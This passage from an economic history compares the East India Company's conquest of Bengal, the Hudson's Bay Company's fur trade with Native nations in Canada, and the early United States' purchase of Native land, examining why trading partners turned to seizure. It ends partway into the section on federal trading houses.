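Marshall starts from how little had changed by the 1750s. The Company was buying much the same goods as it had for decades, and it did not need territory to do so. Britain had not yet industrialised, and both sides fought with muskets and cannon. The revenue the Company could seize had not grown either. Roy's figures, which come from sources of uneven quality, put the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa at £3.6 million around 1667, £2.8 million in 1707–1709 and £2.6 million in 1764. Neither the gain from trade nor the value of what the Company could seize therefore explains why it took Bengal in 1757 rather than in 1727.

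A better candidate explanation is that the Company's use of force had become more effective. In 1756, 500 badly armed defenders lost Calcutta to the nawab of Bengal. A year later, 3,000 soldiers from Madras overthrew him. The conspiracy against him accounts for part of that difference, but the conspirators would hardly have bargained with the garrison of 1756. The Madras army had the advantage of drill, mobile field guns and regular supplies, which Josiah Child's expedition of 1686 had lacked.

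Roy doubts that superior European military knowledge can explain the outcome, because Indian rulers hired so many European officers that the knowledge soon spread. He is right about the later eighteenth century. Within a few years Mysore, in the south, was pressing the British very hard. But the Company needed its advantage only long enough to gain Bengal's revenue, which then paid for a much larger army.

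Anglo-French rivalry explains how the soldiers came to be in India, but it explains less of what they did in Bengal. The French there were weak, Clive had taken their post before he fought at Plassey, and the wars with Indian states went on after the French defeat of 1761. Welsch adds that a war exported from Europe cannot explain why the first conquest was in Bengal, since the French and British had fought mostly around Madras.

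Bengal in 1756 had a working tax system, great bankers and a rich export trade, and the Company would have had much less to take over if Bengal had been in anarchy. Few historians would now describe it as a vacuum, though older histories gave most of the credit for the conquest to the collapse of the Mughal Empire, which supposedly left a vacuum that peaceful traders had to fill. The empire's break-up did make the conquest easier. Aurangzeb had been able to spare an army for Bombay, whereas Siraj had to face Clive with a divided army and no help from Delhi. But even when the emperor and Awadh joined Mir Kasim in 1764, this partly reunited opposition lost.

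Bengal is one of the clearest cases in the history of empires of individuals gaining first and others bearing the costs later. The Company clerks and officers who made the decisions could make more from one change of nawab than from decades of salary, while the Company and the British state would bear most of the cost if the war went badly. Every use of the army in Indian politics probably involved private payments to officers. Robins dates the peak of speculation in Company shares to 1769. In 1772 the Company had to ask the government for help. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed an Act that tightened control over it.

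Still, the Company's employees had been enriching themselves in Bengal for generations before 1756 without overthrowing anyone. The difference now was that they had an army. They don't seem to have planned to conquer Bengal. Most wanted to keep the nawab's officials away from their trade and to gain concessions and revenue where they could. Clive suggested to the British minister William Pitt in 1759 that Britain might take over Bengal, but he seriously set about it only in 1765, after three changes of ruler had wrecked the nawab's government. The Company took the province through a series of limited seizures, each of which made the next easier.

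### Taxes and soldiers

Roy argues that the Company, once it had Bengal, went on to defeat every other power in India because it was the only state there whose revenue grew while it fought. The others paid for war by giving commanders and local notables the right to collect taxes. This raised soldiers quickly, but it left the ruler with less revenue and with generals who had armies of their own. When the Marathas lost the battle of Panipat in 1761, their commanders reportedly paid attention only to the troops under their immediate command. The income of the Peshwa, the chief Maratha minister, fell from £4 million in 1765 to £2.1 million in 1813, partly because he lost territory and partly because the men who held the tax rights stopped passing the money on.

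Bengal's landlords, the *zamindars*, collected rent from the peasants and owed part of it to the state. If they did not pay, the nawab sent an official with armed men, but this often failed. Between 1770 and 1793 the Company turned the landlords' rights into property that they could sell and defend in court. If a landlord missed a payment, the Company auctioned his land. The Permanent Settlement of 1793 made this system general and fixed each estate's tax permanently. Many great estates broke up, bankers and officials bought the pieces, and the old military landlords disappeared as a class within a few years.

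Revenue rose from about £2 million at the end of the nawabs' rule to over £5 million about twenty-five years after the Company took over. Roy attributes the whole increase to squeezing the landlords harder rather than to better harvests. The money paid for soldiers with regular wages and a single chain of command. The Company's forces grew from the 3,000 men it fielded at Plassey to a standing army of 153,000 in 1808.

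This cannot explain Plassey or Buxar, because the Company did not yet have the revenue, and for years after 1765 it collected taxes much as the nawabs had. Roy also grants that the Company was lucky to hold rich land. Bengal yielded about £52 a square mile in 1795, compared with about £14 in Mysore in 1799. But the nawabs had held the same land and were still militarily weak, so he concludes that rich land alone does not explain the Company's success.

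His figures are also relevant to the directors' earlier belief that conquest would not pay. In 1796–1797 military costs took 81 per cent of the revenue of the three British presidencies. The Company borrowed heavily to fund its wars, almost entirely from lenders in India, and its debt rose from 120 per cent of annual revenue in 1793 to over 300 per cent in 1809. Conquest made the Company a great military power and enriched many officers and officials, but it did surprisingly little for shareholders.

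### Buying cloth with Bengal's own taxes

The most immediate change in trade was that the Company stopped sending silver to Bengal. According to the 1773 *Third Report* of the House of Commons Committee of Secrecy, the Company first spent Bengal's tax revenue on civil government and the army. It sent some of the rest to the other presidencies and to China, and used the balance to buy goods for sale in London. The Company spent about £500,000 of Bengal's taxes in this way in 1766 and £700,000 a year in 1767 and 1768. By the late 1770s it was sending home more than £1 million worth of Bengal goods a year for which Bengal received nothing.

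Other nations also brought less silver to Bengal. The Company's employees needed to get their fortunes to Europe, so they lent money in Bengal to the Dutch, French and Danish companies, which repaid them in Europe. Those companies then bought Bengal's cloth with wealth that had come from Bengal.

The Company's exports from Asia rose from 8.3 million guilders a year (about £690,000) in 1758–1760 to 23.1 million (about £1.9 million) in 1777–1779. Most of this growth was tribute, though in London the arriving cargoes would have looked like thriving trade. In 1770 a famine killed between one and ten million people in Bengal, and the Company kept up its purchases of cloth throughout.

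### Weavers lose the power to refuse

The weavers' bargaining power had come from having many customers, and the Company set about reducing that number. Prakash finds that within months of Plassey its agents were seizing cloth woven for the Dutch. In October 1758 the Dutch complained that the English were tearing unfinished pieces off the looms. In the early 1760s the Company's residents in two districts had orders to make sure that the best weavers worked only for the Company, which paid them well below the market price. By 1767 the Dutch had given up on open competition and asked the Company to assign them weavers. In 1775 the government at Calcutta announced that every weaver was free to deal with whomever he pleased, which suggests that in practice weavers were not.

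In Dacca, for example, a city famous for its muslins, the Company bought only about a quarter of the output, but its agents controlled all of it. They put the Company's mark on whatever cloth they liked and sold it as they saw fit. They pressed weavers to accept advances too large to repay within a year, keeping them permanently in debt. The same agent lent the money, valued the cloth, kept the accounts, decided what the weaver still owed and had him locked up if he didn't pay. Few weavers could keep accounts of their own. The agents kept much of the gain, and the Company sold this cloth in London at a loss.

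Despite its power as a buyer, the Company still had trouble getting good cloth at a profit. In *Contracts, hold-up, and exports*, Kranton and Swamy (2008) built a simple model of dealings between an exporter and its producers and applied it to the Company's records. Either side can break its promise. The producer may take an advance and sell the goods to someone else, and the exporter or its agent may refuse to pay the agreed price once the goods are ready. Economists call both hold-up, because one side exploits the fact that the other has already committed money or work.

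Rival buyers protect weavers from being underpaid, but they also make it easier for weavers to cheat the Company. Suppose a weaver receives 6 rupees in advance for a piece of cloth and is due 4 more on delivery, but the agent then offers him only 1. If a Dutch buyer would pay 9, the weaver can refuse the agent's offer, repay the advance and still have 3 left. But he could also sell the cloth to the Dutch buyer and disappear with the advance. If the Company drives the Dutch away, it protects its advance, but the weaver then has no better offer than the agent's 1 rupee. A weaver who expects to be cheated will weave badly, or give up weaving if he can.

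Kranton and Swamy use this tension to work out when such purchasing succeeds and when it fails. Their cases are the Company's cotton textile business, its opium monopoly and contract farming today. The Company went further in opium than it ever did in cloth, and from 1773 it was the only legal buyer of opium in Bengal. Growers worked on advances, and the monopoly outlived the Company. The model suggests that such a monopoly must shut out competing buyers and also stop its own agents from cheating the growers. At Dacca, the Company had failed to stop its agents from cheating the weavers.

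The damage coercion did to the industry as a whole is less certain. Dacca's output fell from about £300,000 a year before the Company's dominance to £200,000 in 1776, but Prakash suggests in *From Negotiation to Coercion* that the usual picture of a ruined textile industry in Bengal may need substantial revision, because who received the proceeds is a separate question from how much cloth people made. The export figures are consistent with this. An industry can produce more while its workers receive less, which benefits a conqueror who depends on skilled labour.

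### What the Company left to the princes

After Buxar the Company could probably have annexed Awadh, but it gave the territory back to its ruler in return for 5 million rupees, an alliance and a British garrison. It left Muhammad Ali in charge of Arcot until he died, and helped him to conquer his neighbours. When it finally destroyed the regime in Mysore in 1799, it divided much of the territory with its allies and restored an older royal family to rule the rest. In 1853 Indian princes still collected about £13 million in revenue, compared with £21 million in British territory. The princes' states covered about two fifths of the subcontinent when British rule ended in 1947.

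The Company could take much of a state's revenue without conquering it. In the later 1780s Awadh was paying the Company about 74 per cent of its revenue for military protection, largely against dangers that the Company could make better or worse. The ruler kept his throne, his court and the job of collecting the taxes. In some ways this suited the Company better than conquest, since the ruler had to find the money whatever the harvest was like and his subjects blamed him for the taxes.

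Direct rule was expensive because officials, courts and police had to cover a territory whether or not it produced anything. Roy therefore uses revenue per square mile as a rough guide to how a region's revenue compared with the cost of ruling it. In 1853 the Bengal Presidency yielded about £72 a square mile, Hyderabad £19 and Mewar, in the dry north-west, £11. At an assumed cost of £20 a square mile, Bengal would have left a surplus of £52 and Mewar a loss of £9. A prince who already had officials, local knowledge and some claim to his people's loyalty could govern for less and also pay tribute.

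The pattern has exceptions. Travancore, in the far south, yielded £57 a square mile and kept its own ruler, while the Company annexed the Punjab in 1849 although it yielded only £12. The Punjab had a powerful army and lay on an exposed frontier, so the Company evidently considered more than taxes. A prince who gave no trouble was more likely to be left alone, but he was safe only as long as he remained useful.

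Paying tribute to the Company bankrupted Awadh's rulers and made them lose control of their own tax collectors. British officials then cited the resulting misgovernment as a reason to remove them, and the Company annexed the country in 1856. Many of the Bengal army's sepoys came from Awadh, and in 1857 much of that army rebelled. The following year, the British government abolished the Company's rule and promised the remaining princes that it would take no more of their territory.

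## The fur trade in Canada and the Great Lakes, 1670–1885

By 1858, when the British government took over India from the East India Company, the Hudson's Bay Company had been buying furs in North America for 188 years without fighting a war to conquer the people who sold them. Its 1670 charter gave it exclusive trading rights across the lands drained by rivers flowing into Hudson Bay and, under English law, ownership of those lands. This region, called Rupert's Land, covered more than a third of present-day Canada. In practice, Indigenous nations continued to govern it, and for a century the Company's few hundred employees lived mainly in small posts along the bay.

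By 1885 Native nations from the Great Lakes to the Pacific had lost most of their land, and many of their people lived on reserves, small tracts that governments set aside for them. In most places the fur trade had declined first. Historians have long connected the two, but the connection differs by region.

### Hunters, posts and hats

Europeans wanted beaver mostly for hats. The soft underfur has tiny barbs that lock together under pressure, making a felt that keeps its shape in the rain. By the end of the seventeenth century, beaver were running out in Europe, and the best remaining pelts came from places with winters so severe that few Europeans wanted to live there. England exported about 69,500 beaver hats in 1700 and more than 500,000 in 1760, according to the economic historians Carlos and Lewis.

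Native people hunted the animals, carried the furs and did part of the manufacturing by wearing beaver robes. A year or more of wear rubbed off the long outer hairs and softened the skin, and felt-makers had to mix these "coat" pelts with fresh ones. Between 1713 and 1726, coat pelts sold in London for an average of 6.6 shillings and fresh ones for 5.5. In the 1720s felt-makers learned to brush fresh pelts with mercury salts instead, and from 1730 fresh pelts cost more than worn ones in almost every year. Native sellers lost the small premium on worn pelts, but the buyers still needed them to hunt.

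The Company built its posts around Hudson Bay and waited for sellers to come. Many were Cree and Assiniboine middlemen, who collected furs from peoples further inland and sold them European goods at a mark-up. French traders from Montreal travelled inland and bought from the hunters directly. The Company's posts used a unit of account called the "made beaver", the value of one prime pelt. At York Factory, its largest post, a gallon of brandy officially cost 4 made beaver and a blanket cost 7.

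Traders advanced goods in the autumn and collected furs in the spring. This gave hunters powder and shot for the winter, but the trader had to trust them to come back. Both sides exchanged gifts before they traded, because Native leaders regarded the trade as part of an alliance that needed renewing. Many traders married Native women by local custom. A wife's relatives brought in furs, and she often interpreted, prepared skins and made the snowshoes needed for winter travel. Some descendants of these marriages became the Métis, a distinct people of the western plains.

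The posts also relied on their suppliers for food. Native people sold them fish and fowl, and groups of Cree settled nearby to provision them. Later, pemmican, a mixture of dried bison meat and fat, fed the canoe crews. Colonial governments needed Native people for defence too. According to Morin, alliances that Europeans had first made for trade became mainly military as European wars spread to North America.

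Carlos and Lewis estimate that Native people near the Bay put at most a quarter of their labour into the trade. If bargaining had failed, they would have missed their guns and kettles but could still have fed themselves, while the Company would have had nothing to sell. The Company also had too few men to conquer the interior and no way to collect furs there without its inhabitants, so its peaceful conduct in these years is weak evidence of restraint by a stronger power.

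### Prices and beaver on Hudson Bay

A beaver pelt in London usually cost 5 to 5.5 shillings from 1713 to 1722 and 7 to 9 from 1723 to 1745, and averaged over 12 from 1746 to 1763. To find out how much of this increase reached the hunters, Carlos and Lewis built an index of the European goods that Native sellers received for their furs. At the Company's post at Fort Albany, the index stayed near 70 until 1731, then jumped to 81 in 1732 as the French trader La Vérendrye moved into the region. At York Factory, it jumped in 1738, when he opened a post in the hinterland.

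Carlos and Lewis attribute the better terms to both higher hat prices and French competition. The timing suggests that competition mattered a great deal. London prices had risen in 1723, but the Company passed on little of the gain until a rival appeared. Native traders played the English and French off against each other. Competition had similarly protected Bengal's weavers until the East India Company drove off its rivals.

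They were also demanding customers. In 1740 people trading at York Factory spent 44 per cent of their earnings on guns, powder, knives and other equipment, 9 per cent on household goods such as kettles, 24 per cent on alcohol and tobacco, and the remaining 23 per cent on cloth and other luxuries. The brandy came to no more than ten small drinks a year for each adult in the region, which is hard to reconcile with the old view that the trade depended on alcohol. By 1770 the share spent on alcohol and tobacco had risen to 33 per cent, according to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*.

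Carlos and Lewis find that Native hunters brought in more furs when prices rose and spent more of their income on luxuries. Some historians used to argue that hunters wanted a fixed quantity of goods and would therefore bring in fewer furs at higher prices. Instead, the hunters worked harder when the market was strong, with serious consequences for the beaver.

Fort Albany took in roughly 19,000 beaver pelts a year between 1700 and 1720, nearly 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749, fewer than 6,000 in 1756 and 3,600 in 1770. York Factory averaged 34,300 a year from 1740 to 1743 and 15,500 in the 1760s. Nobody counted live beaver, so Carlos and Lewis estimated the population with a standard model from ecology. In the model, a population of *X* animals grows by *aX*(1 − *X*/*K*) a year, where *K* is the most animals a district can hold and *a* is the growth rate of a small population. Hunters can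 take that many each year without reducing the population.

For example, suppose a district can hold 100,000 beaver and *a* is 0.3. A population of 50,000 adds 7,500 a year, which is the largest harvest the district can sustain. A population of 25,000 adds only 5,625, so if hunters keep taking 7,500, the stock shrinks by 1,875 in the first year and by more each year after. In Carlos and Lewis's simulations, the estimated stock stayed close to the level that gives the largest sustainable harvest until the 1730s, then fell to about half that level. Some of the missing pelts may have gone to the French, but overhunting would produce harvests that rise sharply and then collapse, as these did.

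The hunters did not hold back because a family that spared its beaver could not be sure of finding them there the next year. Many Native societies in the region had rules against trapping for trade on someone else's territory, but a traveller could kill beaver there to eat. They held that nobody could refuse a traveller food, which protected hunters from starvation in a bad winter. Competition between buyers thus raised the hunters' income for a generation while depleting the beaver on which their bargaining power depended.

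### War and disease in the trading years

Even where traders and hunters got on well, the trade was part of a violent century and a half. Dutch merchants on the Hudson River sold guns to the Iroquois, a confederacy in what is now New York. In the 1640s and 1650s the Iroquois attacked their neighbours and drove thousands of refugees west. In the early eighteenth century the French and their allies tried to destroy the Fox, who lived west of Lake Michigan. Smallpox also spread along the fur trade routes. In 1781 and 1782 it killed perhaps half or more of the people in many communities that traded with the Hudson's Bay Company.

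European traders also fought each other, and drew Native and Métis people into their quarrels. When Montreal merchants formed the North West Company and challenged the Hudson's Bay Company across the interior, both companies handed out more alcohol to win customers. In 1816, after two years of conflict over pemmican supplies, Métis allied with the North West Company killed 21 of their opponents at Seven Oaks, near what is now Winnipeg.

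Hunters also gradually came to depend on European goods. A hunter who had given up the bow needed powder every year and someone to repair his gun in the cold, and the Company eventually had to send out gunsmiths. Together, these changes left many communities smaller and more exposed to a change in the terms of trade than they had been in 1670, though they did not give outsiders control of the interior.

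### The middle ground

The Iroquois wars left a mixture of peoples around the Great Lakes, in a region the French called the *pays d'en haut*, or upper country. Many were refugees in villages where several nations lived under one authority or none. *The Middle Ground* (White, 1991) made famous the ways they and the French dealt with each other there for about a century. For long periods, White writes, Europeans there "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them" and needed them as allies, trading partners, wives and neighbours.

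White lists the conditions under which an empire and peoples without a state developed customs that belonged fully to neither: the two sides were roughly balanced in power, each wanted something the other had, and neither could gather enough force to make the other obey. Each side tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it took to be the other's values. They often got these values wrong, but a mistaken idea could still be useful if both sides accepted it.

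Killings tested the arrangement. French law required the killer's death, while the villagers, whom White calls Algonquians after the main language group, generally expected the killer's people to "cover" the dead with gifts. Officials and chiefs worked out settlements that borrowed from both. The villagers called the French governor Onontio and treated him as a father, who was expected to give generously and settle quarrels among his children. In White's account, the French were strongest when they acted this way and lost their special standing when they used force. The work was expensive and tiresome, and one French officer, Bougainville, complained of its "eternal little detail".

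The historian Gilles Havard disputes this picture. He thinks the French were masters of the region and used mediation to manipulate their allies. James Merrell, who studied the nearby Pennsylvania frontier, found go-betweens whose misunderstandings only increased mistrust. White replies that Native people had invented most of the forms of mediation, and that he never claimed a middle ground existed everywhere. In explaining why a power bargains, mutual understanding matters less than whether the Europeans could have got their way by giving orders. The British tried giving orders in the 1760s, and the result supports White.

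Britain conquered French Canada in 1760. According to the Government of Canada's *In Defence of their Homelands*, British officials no longer felt they had to accommodate Native wishes once the French threat was gone. Their commander cut back the customary gifts. In 1763 the Ottawa leader Pontiac and many other leaders went to war, and their fighters captured eight British forts. The British restored the gifts and the diplomacy. A royal proclamation that October also forbade settlers to take land west of the Appalachians and allowed only the Crown to buy it.

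The Great Lakes nations could no longer threaten to side with France against Britain, but the war showed that they could still make British rule very costly. A new rival, the United States, later made them valuable to Britain again.

### The end of the British-American rivalry

After the American Revolution, Britain had few troops in Canada and needed allies along the lakes, so its agents steadily supplied the Native nations there with presents. Warrick (1956) finds in *The American Indian Policy in the Upper Old Northwest* that before the War of 1812 the United States took little interest in the great nations of the upper lakes, where British influence was almost unchallenged.

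During the War of 1812, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh led an alliance of many nations beside the British. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Aboriginal Title and the War of 1812* says that Canada's defence would probably have failed without them. American troops killed Tecumseh in 1813, and his alliance largely fell apart. Britain had supported a Native buffer state between Canada and the United States, but it dropped the idea in the peace talks. In the Treaty of Ghent, signed in December 1814, both governments agreed to return the lands that Native nations had held before the war. No Native nation signed the treaty, and nobody enforced that promise.

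The National Park Service's *Erosion of the Middle Ground* treats the treaty as the end of a system in which Native nations had pitted empires against each other for nearly two centuries. Those nations kept some influence for a time. British traders and agents remained powerful around the lakes for almost another decade, and Kiel's *Re-drawing the Line* describes American officials building forts because they feared another British-backed rising. The fear was unfounded, as Britain was making peace with the United States and turning from furs to grain and raw materials. The United States could proceed with buying Native land and removing Native people.

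*Stage Three*, a chapter in the 1996 report of Canada's Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, lists three changes that came close together on the Canadian side: the arrival of settlers, the decline of the eastern fur trade and the loss of the military alliance. By 1812 settlers outnumbered Native people by as much as 10 to 1 in Upper Canada, now southern Ontario. Between 1815 and 1825 the Crown made a series of treaties that cleared the southern part of the colony for settlement. In 1830 the government moved Indian affairs from the military to civilian officials, who sought to turn Native people into Christian farmers.

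These causes overlapped and are hard to separate, but settler numbers alone do not fully explain the change. Native people were already a small minority in the colony in 1812, yet British officers courted their leaders because they expected a war. Once the officers stopped expecting one, they saw the same Native communities as an expense.

### A single buyer in Rupert's Land

Statistics Canada records that by 1816 the two Canadian fur companies had absorbed or ruined eleven other partnerships, and competition had brought both close to ruin. In 1821 they merged under the Hudson's Bay Company's name, and the new firm obtained a legal monopoly from Hudson Bay to the Pacific. Its chief officer in North America, George Simpson, closed dozens of posts and cut the staff, according to *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly (1821-1850)*.

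The merger removed the competition that had kept up the prices hunters received for their furs. In 1822 Simpson wrote that the best way to control Native people was to let them "feel their dependence upon us". He reduced gifts and credit, and ordered posts to limit the number of beaver they bought in districts where the animals had grown scarce. The Company could conserve beaver there because no competitor would take the animals it left. South of the Columbia River, where it did have competitors, he told his trappers to strip the country of furs so that Americans would have no reason to come.

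For nearly fifty years the Company was the only large buyer in most of Rupert's Land. It paid hunters less than it would have under competition, but it did not take their land, because the land was valuable to it mainly as a place where other people caught animals. Farmers would have driven the animals away. According to KnowBC's *Empty Land or Stolen Land*, a naval officer reported that on Vancouver Island, where Britain wanted a colony, the Company had no use for colonists and needed to trade with the Native inhabitants.

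The fur business was weakening. Silk replaced beaver in fashionable men's hats, and the beaver market collapsed in the 1840s. American competition returned from the south late in that decade. The Company still made money trading marten, muskrat and other furs, but people in London and Canada had begun to ask whether its land might be worth more as farms. Parliament investigated the Company in 1857, and its exclusive trading rights in the territories beyond Rupert's Land expired in 1859.

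In 1863 a group of financiers called the International Financial Society bought control of the Hudson's Bay Company and resold the shares to the public. Most of the new shareholders cared more about land speculation and western development than furs, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *The Selling of the Hudson Bay Company*. The hunters, posts and furs were the same as the year before, so the shift in priorities came from the change in ownership.

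Canada became a self-governing federation in 1867, the same year that the United States bought Alaska. Canadian and British ministers feared that the Americans would take the prairies next, and pressed the Hudson's Bay Company to sell. It gave up Rupert's Land in 1869–70 in return for £300,000, the land around its posts and a claim to one twentieth of the fertile belt in the south. The cash was a single payment of about four shillings a square mile, whereas the Bengal Presidency had been yielding around £72 a square mile in revenue every year. This difference helps explain why the East India Company became a government while the Hudson's Bay Company, which had no existing tax system to take over, remained a trading business for so long.

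Nobody had consulted the people who lived there, including about 12,000, most of them Métis, in the Red River settlement around present-day Winnipeg. When Canadian surveyors arrived in 1869, a Métis force led by Louis Riel stopped them, kept out the new governor and set up its own government. Canada agreed to create the province of Manitoba and promised 1.4 million acres for Métis families, but the families ended up with little of it because of delays, fraud and sales at low prices. Soldiers who set out from Ontario in May 1870 to secure the settlement took about three months to reach it.

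### Treaties as the bison disappeared

Further west, Canada had bought the Company's claim but had hardly any of its own people there. It wanted to settle farmers and build a railway without paying for wars like those of the United States. Between 1871 and 1877 its officials signed the first seven of eleven Numbered Treaties, which covered the prairies and part of the woodlands to the east. Under Treaty 6, which Cree and other leaders signed in 1876, each family of five was to receive one square mile of reserve land, and each person $5 a year.

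According to *Stage Three*, the Crown regarded these treaties as little more than land purchases, while the Native signatories thought they were making a lasting alliance between nations that would share the land. Both views had precedents. The fur trade had given Native leaders two centuries of experience with agreements that the parties renewed every year with gifts, and nothing in that experience resembled a permanent sale.

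The plains nations were negotiating while their main source of food disappeared. People had killed bison for pemmican for decades, and a growing market for robes and hides made the slaughter much faster. Thompson Rivers University's *Settler Colonialism & Treaty Peoples* links this faster slaughter to railways, repeating rifles and industrial demand for leather driving belts. By the usual estimate, about 30 million bison lived on the North American plains around 1800. By the end of the 1870s the herds were gone from the Canadian plains, and by the late 1880s only about a thousand bison survived on the continent.

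People could refuse a bad offer as long as they had bison to hunt. The Cree leaders at the Treaty 6 negotiations saw the danger of losing the bison and obtained a promise of help in time of famine. Another Cree leader, Big Bear, refused to sign, hoping that a united front of several nations would win better terms. He held out for six years but signed in December 1882, when his people were starving.

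Officials then withheld rations from people who would not move to their reserves. The plains had been violent since before the police arrived in 1874. In 1873, for instance, wolf hunters and whisky traders killed at least twenty Nakoda people in the Cypress Hills. By then neither the Company nor anyone else needed the plains nations' goodwill to supply canoe brigades with food.

In 1885 Riel led a second Métis rising, on the Saskatchewan River, and some Cree fighters took up arms separately. In 1870 an army had taken three months to make the journey west. This time most of the railway was in place, and troops from the east began arriving within about two weeks, so distance no longer did much to protect the people there. The troops ended the rising in two months. The government hanged Riel and eight Native men that November, the same month workers finished the Canadian Pacific Railway.

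### British Columbia after 1858

Europeans began trading for sea otter skins on the Pacific coast in the 1770s, and later traded at the Hudson's Bay Company's inland posts. In *Indian-European relations in British Columbia*, the thesis behind his book *Contact and Conflict*, Fisher (1974) argues that both sides benefited during this period. Traders were "both unable and unwilling" to force major changes on Native societies, whose members could adopt what suited them. He dates the end of this period to 1858, when miners found gold on the Fraser River.

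Tens of thousands of miners came north that year, most of them from California. *How the Fraser River Gold War Changed Canada* (Kilian, 2018) gives as many as 100,000, but most estimates are far lower. The miners dug up the river banks where the Nlaka'pamux fished for salmon, and both sides killed people. Companies of armed miners burned villages before leaders on both sides made peace in August. Unlike the fur traders, the miners didn't need Native people to supply them with furs, and the settlers who followed wanted the valley floors. In Fisher's account, Native people had become irrelevant to the province the settlers were building.

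Control over land policy also shifted after James Douglas, a career fur trader, retired as governor of the colony in 1864. Douglas had bought some land on Vancouver Island by treaty, and on the mainland he had told officials to let Native communities mark out the reserves they wanted. After he left, officials who answered to settlers shrank many of those reserves and denied that Native people had any title for the government to buy. Settlers could claim 160 acres each, while the officials thought ten acres was enough for a Native family.

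Critics have challenged Fisher's claim that Native people became irrelevant. In *Indians at Work* (1978), Rolf Knight argued that they remained the main labour force in British Columbia's resource industries until about 1905. Sawmills, canneries and fields needed workers, and the population figures support his argument. Native people outnumbered everyone else in the province by nearly three to one in 1871, and non-Native residents did not become a majority until 1891, according to KnowBC.

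Burrows (1986), in *A Much-Needed Class of Labour*, thinks Fisher and Knight are both partly right, depending on the region. He studied about 3,800 people in the southern interior, which had fewer settlers than the south coast. Their recorded income rose from $36 per person in 1897 to $106 in 1910, and wages made up between a third and a half of it. Some of the early increase probably reflects better record-keeping, because in 1901 the government told its agents to stop sending in figures too low for anyone to live on. Even so, these people earned about as much a day as white labourers. They told a royal commission that they could not farm all their land, in some cases because settlers had restricted their access to water.

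John Lutz takes the objection further in his book *Makúk*. Horton (2009), in a review, calls the book a long overdue rebuttal of Fisher, since Lutz shows Native people working for wages well into the twentieth century. In an interview for TRU Open Learning's *HIST 1121*, Lutz dates the turning point to 1885. The railway brought white immigrants from the east within days, and its completion left thousands of Chinese workers unemployed. Native workers had been able to turn down a low wage and go back to fishing, but the Chinese workers had no such alternative and took what employers offered. In the same period the government banned the potlatch, a ceremony in which hosts gave away accumulated wealth. Potlatches had been a main reason for Native people to earn money. From the 1930s, restrictions on hunting and fishing also removed much of their alternative to wage work.

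J. R. Miller, in a review of *Contact and Conflict*, writes that Fisher reissued the book in 1992 with its text unchanged but conceded that he should have shown more Native resistance. Disease is a harder problem for Fisher's division between a trading period and a settlement period. Smallpox had reached the coast before most traders did, and the epidemic of 1862 killed perhaps half of the Native people there. Blaming only miners and settlers for the collapse of Native power leaves out disease, which was much of the reason so few people could oppose them.

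The critics are right that Native labour mattered for decades after 1858, but governments reduced the reserves even while employers still needed the people who lived on them. An employer could hire a Native cowboy whether or not the cowboy's nation owned the valley, and a man without land was more likely to need the job. Native people's work earned them wages but gave little protection to their land or self-rule, especially since they lost the vote in the 1870s, when they were still the majority.

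### Furs, partners and decisions

The falling value of beaver explains only part of the shift from trade to conquest. The market collapsed in the 1840s, but Canada did not take over the prairies until about 25 years later, and the Pacific fur trade was still running when the gold rush disrupted it. The decline did weaken the people who had a reason to keep settlers out. A richer Hudson's Bay Company might have fought harder in London to keep its territory, though it probably could not have kept it for ever.

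Whether Europeans could replace their Native partners depended on what they needed those partners to do. They never found better hunters. Britain stopped needing Native allies on the Great Lakes once it made peace with the United States, and employers in British Columbia found other labourers after the railway came. On the prairies, the main change was in the business itself, because wheat farmers did not need bison hunters. This was worse for the hunters than facing a cheaper competitor, since lowering their price would not have helped.

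The transfer of decisions from traders to governments had its own effect, and the best evidence comes from British Columbia. Reserve policy there became much harsher within a few years of Douglas's retirement, although Native people were still a large majority in the 1860s and their labour was still valuable. Different incentives explain the change better than any moral superiority among the traders. Douglas had learned his habits in a business that failed if its suppliers stopped coming, while his successors answered to voters who wanted farms.

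The fur trade continued in the far north, where neither governments nor settlers wanted the land for farming. Canada delayed making treaties with the people of the Mackenzie River, even when they asked for help. It signed Treaty 8, which covered the country south of Great Slave Lake, in 1899, after prospectors had begun crossing the area on their way to the Klondike gold fields. The nations further down the river were still selling furs to the Hudson's Bay Company when drillers struck oil at Norman Wells in 1920, and a treaty commissioner arrived the following summer.

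## From buying Native land to taking it in the United States, 1790–1890

The Hudson's Bay Company could leave Native nations on their land because it wanted their furs. The United States wanted the land from the beginning, and usually bought it for about half a century after independence. Federal officials signed hundreds of treaties in which Native nations gave up territory for goods, cash and yearly payments. By the late 1860s the army was fighting nations across the West, and in 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations.

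Two economists used this history to build a well-known model of when a stronger party buys and when it seizes. The model explains much of the shift from buying to taking, but it explains the treaties less well, because they were growing harsher well before fighting became common.

### Why a weak government bought land

After the American Revolution, the United States first tried to take Native land as a prize of war. Many Native nations had sided with Britain, and Windisch (2018) describes how the United States demanded massive cessions in the Ohio Country as compensation. Settlers also moved onto land that treaties had left to Native nations. General Josiah Harmar evicted some of them, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, but more settlers kept coming. By 1786 ten nations and confederacies had formed an alliance, the United Indian Nations.

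The federal army had 1,216 men in 1790. In November 1791, Native fighters killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single morning in western Ohio. The United States needed four more years and a bigger army to force the Native nations there to give up most of Ohio.

In the 1792 *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to David Campbell*, Jefferson, then secretary of state, told a frontier judge that he would rather send troops against squatters than against Indians. He argued that a war would give a few intruders their farms, while everyone else would pay a thousand times the farms' value in taxes.

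The government had other reasons to buy. It was deep in debt, feared an attack from British Canada and hoped to pay its bills by selling land to settlers. A law of 1790 made it the only legal buyer of Native land, and the Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823. Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that the rule's main effect was to stop Americans from bidding against each other. The government could resell land for far more than it paid. In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, about 6 cents an acre, when the government's minimum price to settlers was $1.25 an acre.

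Kades thinks American land law as a whole makes sense as a way for the newcomers to get the continent at the lowest cost to themselves. On this view, they fought few wars because wars were expensive, and they would have been more brutal if that had cost less. Disease weakened the nations selling land, and so did settlers' hunting, which reduced the game that many of them lived on. Neither cost the treasury anything.

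### Trading houses and debts

In the 1790s the government also began running its own trading houses, where Native hunters exchanged skins for manufactured goods. Jefferson, by then president, explained their purpose in a private letter of 27 February 1803, *To Governor William H. Harrison*. Harrison governed the Indiana Territory and negotiated its land treaties.

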